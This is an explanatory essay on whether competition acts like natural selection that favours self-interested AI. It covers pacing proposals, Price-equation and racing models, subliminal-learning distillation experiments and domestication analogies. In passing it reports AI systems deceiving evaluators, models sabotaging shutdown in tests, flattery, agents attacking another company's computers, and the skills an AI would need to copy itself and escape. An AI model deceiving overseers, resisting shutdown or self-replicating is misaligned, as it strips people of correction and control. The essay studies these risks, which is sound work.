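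In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would include a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the law would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait could grow longer over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

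The selection argument would predict the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90, since a company loses ground by waiting alone but not by waiting with its competitors. The gap might also just reflect caution about an untested rule, which Amodei describes as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the voluntary wait absurdly short. He supposes that superhuman AI might be six generations of models away. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because a company could keep using its previous model for research in the meantime.

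Amodei also thinks that competition can reward safety. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says the other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few of these conversations. This "race to the top" is selection working in people's favour, and the scarce resource is talent. It works only if applicants can see the practice and care about it, so it is less likely to discourage risks that a company hides. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same.

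Any agreement strong enough to restrain competition also gives power to whoever enforces it. Bostrom conceded this about his singleton, and Mowshowitz reports that some opponents see even the July letter as a step towards international tyranny. An agreement among the leading companies could also protect them from newcomers. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the letter, acknowledged that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts that much of the worry is sincere but thinks it is mixed with self-interest and elitism. He rejects putting advanced AI into the right hands as a solution, because struggles over limited resources can corrupt any person, company or country.

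Goertzel uses the distinction between selection among individuals and selection among groups, which reveals a further problem with Amodei's plan. Amodei wants American companies to slow down together, but he opposes letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first and wants to keep restrictions on chip exports to China. Companies would compete less with one another, but countries would keep competing. According to Goertzel, critics in Beijing dismissed the September proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Bostrom had warned that if only one country restrained selection, it would reappear among countries.

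Some details of Amodei's proposals would limit the concentration of power. Outside evaluators would check compliance, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that US states should be free to pass stricter laws and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A waiting period for every leading developer also gives officials less discretion than letting them choose who may build AI, though it would still leave the leading companies ahead. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan has met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

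## Does the argument hold when it is written as a model?

In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments where a model would have been more useful. He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without one.

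Cowen wanted any model to include two conditions. The first is that people, at least early on, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Cowen doubted that people would look for ruthless AIs, because few look for ruthless employees.

The second condition is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which reward a worker for results when the employer can't observe all of the work. In theory, such a contract can get the best possible result from a worker who doesn't mind risk, because that worker can bear all the gains and losses. A worker who dislikes risk does less work than would be ideal, but often still does a fair amount. If an AI did nothing useful, people might stop investing in it, and it would stop spreading.

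The second condition is the weaker of the two, because a contract can motivate an AI only if the AI wants what people offer and can't simply take it.

### Selection and retraining in one equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is how much of the trait a system has, and z̄ is the average across all systems. If the trait is self-interest, Δz̄ is the change in average self-interest from one round to the next. A system's fitness, *w*, is the number of copies and successors it has in the next round, and w̄ is the average fitness. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a system and the average of its successors. E is an average over all systems. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to have more successors.

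Cowen's first condition implies that the first term, selection, could be negative for self-interest. If people copy the AIs that please them, and self-interested AIs please them less, self-interest will become rarer. Hendrycks expects the term to be positive because he thinks competition will reward AIs with fewer scruples.

The second term is change in transmission, which is any difference between systems and their successors. Frank (2011) notes in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that this change often works against selection in biology. For AI, it includes deliberate retraining, which could remove a trait from every successor in one round.

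Transmission can also increase self-interest. Training that rewards finishing tasks at any cost could make each version more self-interested than the last, even if no version spread faster than another. Instrumental convergence could have the same effect if each generation planned better than the one before and so saw more use in power. The older argument is therefore about the second term, transmission, while Hinton and Hendrycks add a claim about the first, selection.

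The total could be positive or negative, and the Price equation alone can't determine which. The equation is a mathematical identity, so it holds whatever the numbers are. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* points out that it therefore does not predict change by itself. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) adds that applying it outside biology is not always straightforward. With AI, for example, someone must first decide which systems count as a model's successors.

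Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from the Price equation and adapts evolutionary theory to AIs that design their own successors. Biological mutations are usually small, but an AI could design a successor very different from itself. Harris therefore models evolution as a branching tree of programs, in which people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. Average fitness does not have to rise in this model, because a program could design a worse successor, which could then design an even worse one.

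Harris can guarantee that fitness approaches its maximum only by also assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which goes on producing identical copies.

Even then, fitness may not be what people want. Suppose an AI's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving evaluators, and the two evolve independently. Harris proves that, under the same assumptions, both approach their maximum. This is a problem for Cowen's first condition, because people may be pleased by an AI that only appears to serve them. Harris suggests allocating computing power through objective tests instead of human judgment. AIs might still cheat on the tests, but selection would no longer specifically reward deceiving people.

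### How fast a small advantage spreads

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose that 1% of AI systems have a self-interested trait and that they spread 5% faster than the rest in each cycle of training and release. The odds of picking a self-interested system at random start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.05 per cycle. They reach 1 to 1, or half of all systems, after

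ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 cycles.

With a 50% advantage, it takes about 11 cycles.

Lo and Zhao (2026) assume in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that a cycle lasts between three months and a year. At that pace, the 5% advantage would take 24 to 94 years to produce a majority, and the 50% advantage would take three to 11. A slight advantage would therefore leave people a long time to notice the change, unless AIs began to copy themselves much faster than companies release new models.

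People could also intervene. Let *s* be the advantage and *m* the share of self-interested systems that developers find and delete in each cycle. The odds now change by a factor of (1 + *s*)(1 − *m*) per cycle, so the trait stops spreading when

*m* = *s*/(1 + *s*).

If self-interested systems have a 5% advantage, developers would have to catch about 4.8% of them per cycle to hold the trait in check, so catching one in 20 would be enough to do this indefinitely. If the advantage is 50%, they would have to catch one in three. Retraining these systems would work slightly better than deleting them, because each retrained system would add to the number without the trait.

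The calculation assumes that all self-interested systems are equally easy to catch. If instead one in 100 of them, or 0.01% of all systems, can hide perfectly, deletion still holds the visible ones at about 1%. But developers can't detect the hidden ones, which grow by 5% per cycle relative to everything else and make up half of all systems after about 189 cycles. That is about twice as long as self-interested systems would take to reach half without deletion.

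Harsher penalties for unhelpful AIs do not necessarily favor helpful ones. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping people reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the AIs that don't pretend or escape, and an AI they judge unhelpful loses part of its growth as a penalty. Helpful AIs outgrow all the others only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If it is lower, AIs that openly ignore people outgrow them. If it is higher, mistaken penalties slow helpful AIs so much that pretending becomes the better strategy. Better evaluation would widen this range.

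### When resources bring more resources

In the example above, a system's advantage stays the same however large its share becomes. In Hinton's example of the two chatbots, growth speeds up as resources accumulate. A simple way to model this is

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*²

where *x* is the system's resources, *t* is time, and *k* measures how well the system turns resources into more resources. Doubling *x* makes growth four times as fast. A system that starts with *x*₀ has

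*x* = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*)

which becomes infinite at time 1/(*kx*₀). Nothing real grows to infinity, but this runaway time shows which system pulls ahead.

If two chatbots start with equal resources and one has a *k* that is 5% higher, its resources become infinite first in the model, when its rival has only 21 times what it started with. This fits Hinton's story well.

The result changes if the self-interested chatbot arrives late. Suppose an incumbent has 99 units of resources, and the self-interested newcomer has one unit and a *k* that is 5% higher. The incumbent runs away at time 1/(99*k*) and the newcomer at 1/(1.05*k*), about 94 times as late. To win, the newcomer would need a *k* more than 99 times the incumbent's. Strong feedback therefore makes an early lead matter far more than a slight difference in character.

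The table shows what happens to this newcomer under three rules of growth, if both systems draw on a fixed total of resources.

| How growth rises with resources | Equation | The newcomer's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than in proportion | d*x*/d*t* = *kx*² | Almost nothing |
| In proportion | d*x*/d*t* = *kx* | Almost everything |
| Slower than in proportion | d*x*/d*t* = *k*√*x* | About 52% |

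Biologists know these patterns from research on the origin of life. Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed the hypercycle, a ring of self-copying molecules in which each helps the next to multiply. *Hypercycle* calls competition between these rings "one-for-ever selection", because once one has won, even a more efficient one is very unlikely to replace it. This may be why all life uses essentially the same genetic code.

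Eörs Szathmáry and Irina Gladkih showed that slower-than-exponential growth, as in the last row, can let competitors coexist. *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* simulated such growth and found that most competing molecules survived if populations were large and copying speeds differed only slightly.

The feedback Hinton describes could therefore support or undermine his conclusion. If the leading AI cares about people, strong feedback would help it stay ahead of a slightly more selfish rival, which would support Hinton's hope that benevolent AIs could police the others. If the leader is self-interested, a kinder AI that arrives later has almost no chance of overtaking it. In both cases, the character of the first AI to pull ahead matters more than the traits selection would favour over a long contest.

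Which equation best fits AI is an empirical question. AI that speeds up AI research makes the first row of the table a better fit, while scarce chips, diminishing returns and rivals who copy successful methods favour the last.

### Can people make helpfulness pay?

Lo and Zhao model something close to Cowen's first condition. An AI can put all its resources into spreading, or it can give up a fraction *c* of its normal growth to help people. People reward some AIs with extra resources worth a fraction *B* of normal growth. Let *r* be how much likelier a helpful AI is than an unhelpful one to receive the reward. If people can tell the two apart at all, selection favours AIs that always help when

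*rB* ≥ *c*.

This resembles Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness (*r*). If people reward 80% of helpful AIs and 20% of the others, *r* is 0.6. If helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, the reward must then be at least 17%. If people can't tell which AIs are helpful, *r* is zero and no reward is large enough.

Lo and Zhao show that depending on people is not enough to keep machines kind, though Butler expected it would be. An AI that makes people richer also helps its competitors, since richer people can support more AIs of every kind. Helpfulness spreads only if the benefits return to the AIs that provide it.

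Helpfulness can survive even when everyday rewards don't make up for the growth lost by helping. A failure in shared software or hardware can disable many copies of a model at once, and people may repair the helpful ones first. If such failures happen in 2% of cycles, helping reduces growth by 5%, and people offer no everyday rewards, priority in repairs can sustain helpful behaviour at most 40% of the time. This limit is lower if AIs can repair themselves or people misjudge which ones to repair. People may also leave the work of judging AIs to others, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute.

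These incentives have to last. Lo and Zhao model what happens if people stop controlling which AIs spread and stop favouring the helpful ones. If being helpful reduces an AI's spread by 5% per cycle, and there are 50 cycles in a human generation, the ratio of fully helpful to unhelpful AIs would fall to about 8% of its starting value in that time. But the model leaves out much of what companies do when they choose and retrain AIs, and Lo and Zhao present its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

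*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2023) reaches a bleaker conclusion using an economic model in which profit-maximising firms use AI to help produce and promote more AI. Unless the AIs are perfectly transparent, machines that promote themselves can displace machines that serve production efficiently. The only stable competitive outcome leaves people with catastrophically little to consume. Because firms in the model choose AIs for profit, Cowen's point that people choose the AIs does not by itself refute Hendrycks. But perfect transparency is a demanding standard, and Lo and Zhao's model suggests that imperfect judgment can sometimes be good enough.

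*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) examines whether AIs could keep one another helpful after people had lost control. In its model, AI farmers grow either hops or barley, trade to make beer, and then choose how much beer to give people and how much to invest in more farms. Each farmer follows a short written constitution, which new farms inherit. Farmers who give beer away expand more slowly, so generosity tends to disappear.

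Farmers can resist this by refusing to trade with selfish partners. In Chassang's mathematical model, a rule of trading only with farmers who share isn't enough, because generous farmers who drop the rule lose nothing, so it can gradually disappear. A stricter rule also requires partners to enforce it themselves. A population that follows the stricter rule can drive out a few selfish newcomers, but it can't withstand a long series of mutations. In a population of ten farms that give away half their beer, with very rare mutations in both directions, the strict enforcers would be in control only about 0.2% of the time.

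Chassang also ran the game in runs of 100 rounds, with an OpenAI language model controlling 100 farms. Farmers who started out only generous gave people about 14% of the beer over the whole run. Ordinary enforcers, who also refused to trade with selfish partners, gave 22%, and strict enforcers gave 27%. But the strict enforcers rejected so many trades that people received hardly any more beer from them than from the ordinary enforcers. By the last 20 rounds, all three groups were giving away only about 6%. A "pragmatic" rule, under which farmers share and exclude others only when enough farmers follow the same rule, kept sharing higher for longer.

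Mutations were frequent in the simulation, and farmers were asked to revise their constitutions after each round to record what they had learned about growing crops. Practical advice often replaced the generous principles. In terms of the Price equation, part of their decline came from transmission, so protecting the original principles better might have slowed it even if competition had stayed the same.

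### Races between developers

Other models concern developers' choices rather than AIs' traits, so they bear on Hendrycks's first premise, that competition weakens safety. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe it as a game in which each developer makes one permanent decision, and the incentive to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety.

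*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a series of rounds. Safe developers give up some payoff in each round and advance at speed 1, while unsafe ones give up nothing and advance faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, or shares it in a tie, but skipping safety measures increases the chance of a disaster.

In a simplified example, a race between two developers is a prisoner's dilemma. They split a prize of 100 if they tie, and skipping safety brings a 30% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. If both are safe, each gets 50. A developer who skips safety alone wins the race and expects 70. If both skip it, each expects 35.

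Evolutionary game theory assumes that successful strategies spread, so unsafe development can take over even where safe development would leave everyone better off. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) identifies this as the case that calls for regulation. It also warns that in some short races, punishing every unsafe developer can do harm by slowing beneficial innovation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) suggests that regulators might not have to influence everyone, because if some companies or countries have much more influence than others, changing the behaviour of a few could shift the rest.

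These results depend heavily on how much the winner gets. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models largely assume an arms race or a winner-takes-all prize, although AI development need not work that way. For example, companies can share safety tests or agree to share extraordinary profits more widely.

Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption of a single prize. Two firms earn profits continuously and can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can restrain themselves without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending largely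 on what each firm expects the other to do.

For example, suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed. Both firms would then do better by slowing to the pace of safety research if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5% a year. They still might not slow down, because each might gain by moving ahead alone. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, and harder when firms work in secret, because a firm can then build up a lead before its rival can respond.

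Other models change who is racing or what the race affects. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, which it compares to the United States and China, but acknowledges that the real race may have many more. Gan (2026) reports in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows that splitting the same resources among more developers shifts spending towards speed. An agreement between two leading companies might therefore become less effective as new competitors enter.

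The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down only to protect their own profits. If they also considered harm to the public, restraint would be easier. A sudden catastrophe would give even selfish firms a reason to be careful, but the gradual loss of control that Hendrycks describes might not, because profits could keep rising while people lost influence.

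## Is competition among AI systems really natural selection?

Calculations of how fast a trait spreads apply to AI systems only if those systems form a population with parents, offspring and inherited traits. Some AI systems fit this description better than others. Boudry and Friederich argue that even in a population that meets Lewontin's conditions, selection need not favour selfish systems.

### A few originals and millions of variants

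Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and each offers a few at a time. If five companies each offered three models, selection would act on 15 variants.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, are far more numerous. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many were made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. One IBM language model had 146 descendants. Eighteen were made directly from it, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

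Laufer and colleagues treated each model's labels, such as its licence, languages and tasks, as a kind of DNA. Models in the same family had more in common than models picked at random, but models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would have the opposite effect, because each model would differ from the parent in its own way. The developers must have been making similar changes independently.

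About 15% of derived models had a different licence from their parent. Surprisingly, these changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Descriptions of parent models were, on average, about twice as long as those of their offspring, and about 30% of derived models had descriptions that mentioned automatic generation.

This is good evidence of variation and inheritance, but weaker evidence of selection. In the Price equation, a change between parent and offspring counts as transmission rather than selection. Showing selection would require evidence that models with permissive licences or short descriptions leave more descendants. Labels are also a poor guide to behaviour, and a model's licence does not indicate whether the model seeks power. The study does show how a population of models can shift in a direction that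 nobody planned. Probably no one wanted open models to come with less documentation, but each developer saved a little effort by writing less.

### What one model inherits from another

A fine-tuned model inherits all its parent's weights as a starting point. Distillation is a looser form of inheritance, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The student may be smaller or have a different design, and it need not copy any of the teacher's weights.

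Biology also has cases where a parent determines the form of its offspring without supplying any material. Godfrey-Smith (2009) calls this "formal reproduction" in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. A retrovirus such as HIV causes an infected cell to build new viruses out of the cell's own materials. A prion, the misfolded protein behind mad cow disease, makes an existing protein misfold in the same way. Distillation is more like the prion, since the student usually exists already and the teacher reshapes it. Godfrey-Smith is sure that retroviruses evolve but doubts that prions really reproduce.

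Developers use distillation to pass on useful skills, but it can pass on other traits as well. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
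3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers, without telling it to love cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes picks cats much more often than before, although its new training data contained only numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments the filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. In one of Nief and colleagues' own tests, a model called Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards.

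But the effect was fragile. When Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions that the student had seen during training, wolves appeared in only 12.9% of answers. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all the student's weights instead of training a small add-on. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo did find the effect after adjusting all the weights of a much smaller model, so the add-on is not always necessary.

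Selection needs traits that last for more than one generation. Vo and colleagues therefore repeated the training step ten times, each time training a fresh copy of Qwen on numbers generated by the previous model. The first teacher models had a preference for owls and mentioned them in every answer. Their students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation did so in 21.1%. The original Qwen never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

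After the first step, the trait faded by about 10% per generation. A trait that 10% of its bearers' offspring lost in each generation would have to help its bearers spread about 11% faster than their rivals to avoid becoming rarer. Copying a model's weights exactly involves no such loss. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers because an unusually large share of those teachers' output passed the filter. The experiment began with a strong, harmless preference, and a tendency to deceive might fade faster or more slowly.

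When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. A developer who checked only the models' answers would have missed this shift.

Transfer between different models is much weaker. Tang and colleagues compared their students with controls taught by an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of students favoured the chosen animal more than any control did, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training text in a different order, 19% of students did so, with a typical increase of less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either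 direction between Qwen and OLMo, which belong to different model families.

Hidden traits therefore seem to pass mainly between closely related models. A company that trained each model on the output of the last could pass on a trait even after filtering every visible trace of it from the data. These experiments give much less reason to think the trait would spread to a competitor's models.

### What counts as an AI's offspring?

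An AI can spread by gaining copies, users, computing power or successors, and gaining one does not always mean gaining the others. On Hugging Face, the model with the most direct descendants was an image generator called FLUX.1-dev, but the most downloaded was a model that detects explicit images.

Plants present a similar problem. A grove of quaking aspens may look like hundreds of trees but share a single root system. Some biologists count the whole grove as one individual, so they consider a new trunk growth, not reproduction. The ecologist Daniel Janzen went further and described genetically identical dandelions as parts of one large, scattered organism. Godfrey-Smith rejects the idea that offspring must be genetically new. Bacteria often divide without mutating, and if that did not count as reproduction, it would be hard to explain how they evolve.

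By that reasoning, each running copy of a model could count as offspring. But the copies of a commercial chatbot depend on one company, much as aspen trunks depend on their shared roots, and they disappear together if the company withdraws the model. Gaining a million more users might therefore be closer to growth than to reproduction.

Selection would favour whatever pleases people if we measure success by users, but whatever developers want to build on if we measure it by successors. Flattery, for example, helped GPT-4o win users' approval, but a developer can try to train it out of the next model. Successors matter most to an argument about many generations, because a trait cannot build up if it disappears with each model. Users and computing power matter more to how much influence an AI has now.

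### More or less Darwinian

Godfrey-Smith handles such cases by rating populations on several dimensions instead of giving a yes-or-no answer to whether they evolve by natural selection. "Paradigm" cases, which can produce new and complex adaptations, score high on all the important dimensions, while marginal cases score low on at least some. The table applies five of his dimensions to AI.

| Dimension | What it measures | How AI scores |
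|---|---|---|
| Variation | How much individuals differ | Few leading models, but many modified versions |
| Heredity | How closely offspring resemble parents | Perfect for exact copies, lower for distillation and new designs |
| Competition | How far one individual's reproduction reduces that of others | High when systems need the same customers or chips |
| Continuity | Whether small changes in an individual have small effects on its fitness | Uncertain, though developers can skip bad intermediate designs |
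| Intrinsic character | Whether success depends on an individual's own traits | Mixed, since price, marketing and ownership also matter |

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book, explains what happens when a score is very low. If heredity is poor, copying errors destroy useful adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them. If continuity is poor, a population can get stuck with a mediocre design because every small change makes it worse. If success has little to do with an individual's own traits, the population drifts. For instance, an assistant that came preinstalled on a popular phone might spread widely no matter how it behaved.

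A population can also become less Darwinian over time, which Godfrey-Smith calls "de-Darwinizing". The cells in our bodies descend from single-celled creatures that competed. Now a cell's chance of leaving descendants in the next generation depends mostly on whether it belongs to the line that produces eggs or sperm, not on how fast it divides. Cancer is a partial return to that competition. A company might similarly choose which models to develop further instead of letting the fastest-growing one win.

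O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, objects that a single score can hide important differences. Suppose small changes have moderate effects throughout one population, while in another they have no effect half the time and very large effects the other half. The two could have the same average continuity yet evolve quite differently. The same problem arises with AI, because a model's language skills might pass faithfully to its successor while its honesty does not. The framework is therefore more useful for finding what is missing from a comparison with nature than for producing a total score.

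### AI as a domesticated species

Boudry and Friederich use the framework to answer Hendrycks. They point out that AI companies borrow one another's ideas, which mixes the technology's lines of descent, and that engineers can replace a design entirely instead of making small changes. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide both which variants to create and which to keep. They think the choice of which to keep matters more, because even if new variants appeared at random, whoever chose among them would determine what the process favoured.

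Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. Domestication also meets Lewontin's conditions, but the expectation that selection produces selfish creatures comes from evolution in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether the conditions hold, but argue that it is decisive for what evolves.

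Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. According to Boudry and Friederich, saying that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into copying them by producing floppy ears is not strictly false, but it explains nothing because we already know that people like floppy ears. The same objection can be made to Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness.

Biologists usually judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI much more thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and abandon. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich also expect people to try to weed out systems that seem selfish or deceitful.

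They argue that competition need not undermine safety. Flying became much safer even though airlines compete, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The nuclear power industry's safety record also improved over the decades, although some critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

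Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Engineers know many of the ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, but AI has so many uses that nobody can list all its possible failures. Its developers also do not fully understand how it works. But breeders selected plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics, so not knowing how a system works does not by itself make selection blind or cause it to favour selfishness.

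An AI might pretend to be docile so that people keep it. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that did this to protect itself would already be selfish, so the pretence could not explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be responsible, selfishness would have to increase gradually over many generations without developers responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

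Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that none of this makes AI safe. An army could select AIs for their ability to kill, and those AIs would still be domesticated. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could evolve to seek dominance and resist shutdown if they "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing for money and computing time over many generations. This might begin by accident or on purpose. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined a "Robotic Park" in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners make more of themselves.

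### Does selection for usefulness make AI harmless?

LeCun has a simpler reason for optimism. As Boudry and Friederich report, in 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI need not develop human-like drives for dominance, because it did not evolve by natural selection. This is a good reason not to assume that an intelligent system will be ambitious, but it leaves open what later competition might do. It also doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which does not depend on AI's origins.

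*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains more fully why living things have such drives. An organism must constantly rebuild itself or die, so natural selection has given it ways to recognise danger early. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can harm it. An AI, by contrast, does not produce its own parts. The staff and equipment of a data centre keep it running, and its goals come from users. Heylighen argues that because people select AIs for usefulness, AIs tend to be submissive, the opposite of selfish.

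Heylighen concludes that people should not worry about AIs wanting to enslave or exterminate them, but his argument does not support so much confidence. He says that an AI whose power supply failed would stop and not try to restore it. Yet in the Palisade Research tests, AI models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown, and doing so does not require an inborn will to live.

Heylighen also objects to instrumental convergence on the grounds that real-world possibilities multiply too quickly for any computer to work out which actions would best serve a fixed goal. This counts against an AI that calculates the perfect plan, but an AI can settle for any plan that looks good enough, as people do. Heylighen further argues that language models absorb human values from their training text. If they do, they might also pick up a fear of death or a desire for power without having evolved either.

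He does see a danger in AIs that are too agreeable. They can confirm users' delusions, and he links chatbots to cases of psychosis and suicide. Users may enjoy such conversations and come back for more, so selection for what people like can harm them.

Heylighen's own discussion of Goodhart's law helps explain why. According to this law, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. If universities judge scientists by how many papers they publish, scientists may publish more papers of lower quality. Users' approval is likewise only a rough measure of usefulness.

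### How good are people at breeding AI?

Darwin distinguished two ways people change a breed. In methodical selection, breeders aim for a particular result. In unconscious selection, they keep the animals they like best, and the breed changes without anyone intending it. A developer who deletes deceptive models is selecting methodically. Customers who choose the most convenient assistant, and the Hugging Face developers whose documentation kept getting shorter, are closer to selecting unconsciously.

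Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding works best if the people choosing are free to follow their own preferences. A dog breeder can insist on gentleness even if a neighbour does not, but companies under the competitive pressure Hendrycks describes have less freedom to insist on caution.

Airlines are a reassuring example because their customers are at risk in a crash and everyone hears about it. An AI may put other people at more risk than its buyer. If a company uses an AI to mislead the public, the public is harmed while the company gets what it paid for. Fighting dogs are a better comparison in such cases, because their owners want them to be fierce and other people get bitten. Regulators also helped make flying safe, so its history is better evidence for regulation than for competition alone.

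Hendrycks's point about traits that breeders never see goes back to Darwin. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, Darwin writes that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. The equivalent of a visible character in an AI is its behavior while people are observing it.

Selection could spread deception among AIs that have no wish to protect themselves, which weakens the objection that deception presupposes selfishness. Suppose training happens to produce some AIs of this kind that are honest only in situations that resemble a test. Evaluators would approve them along with the honest ones. If their dishonesty also made money, companies might copy them more, and deceit could build up over several generations without any AI having planned it. Boudry and Friederich could reply that profitable deceit has victims, who complain.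 How far it spreads would depend on how quickly the complaints reached someone who could stop it.

Domestication can also go wrong by accident. Crops have sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again, and Boudry and Friederich say this often happened with potatoes. The breeders controlled the plants' reproduction but not all its consequences. They could stop growing a poisonous variety, but it is harder to stop using an AI that people have come to depend on.

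These replies do not restore Hendrycks's conclusion that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. People could select for AIs that are flattering, addictive or harmful to outsiders and still never produce one that tries to preserve itself. But the replies show that controlling reproduction is not enough to make domestication safe. People also need to know what they are selecting and be able to reject it without losing too much.

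### AIs that copy themselves

AI competition would most resemble evolution in the wild if AIs copied themselves and acquired resources without people's help. At present, people own and operate the machinery that copies AIs. That alone does not guarantee control, since an infected cell's own machinery builds new viruses too. Control also depends on whether people can refuse to make the copies.

To survive independently, an AI would need a copy of its own weights, computers to run them on, and a way to keep paying for those computers, or taking them, while people tried to remove it. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested many of the relevant skills separately and found that the best models could do some of the tasks but struggled with others, including keeping copies running for a long time. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so those results are a poor guide to the newest systems.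 The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 showed that AIs can act against another company's computers, but not that they can survive there for months.

Even an AI that could survive on its own would not necessarily evolve. Boudry and Friederich classify most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because they multiply without mutating. A thousand identical copies of an escaped model could cause a lot of damage, but selection would have no differences to act on. That would change if the copies modified themselves or learned different things, and passed those changes on.

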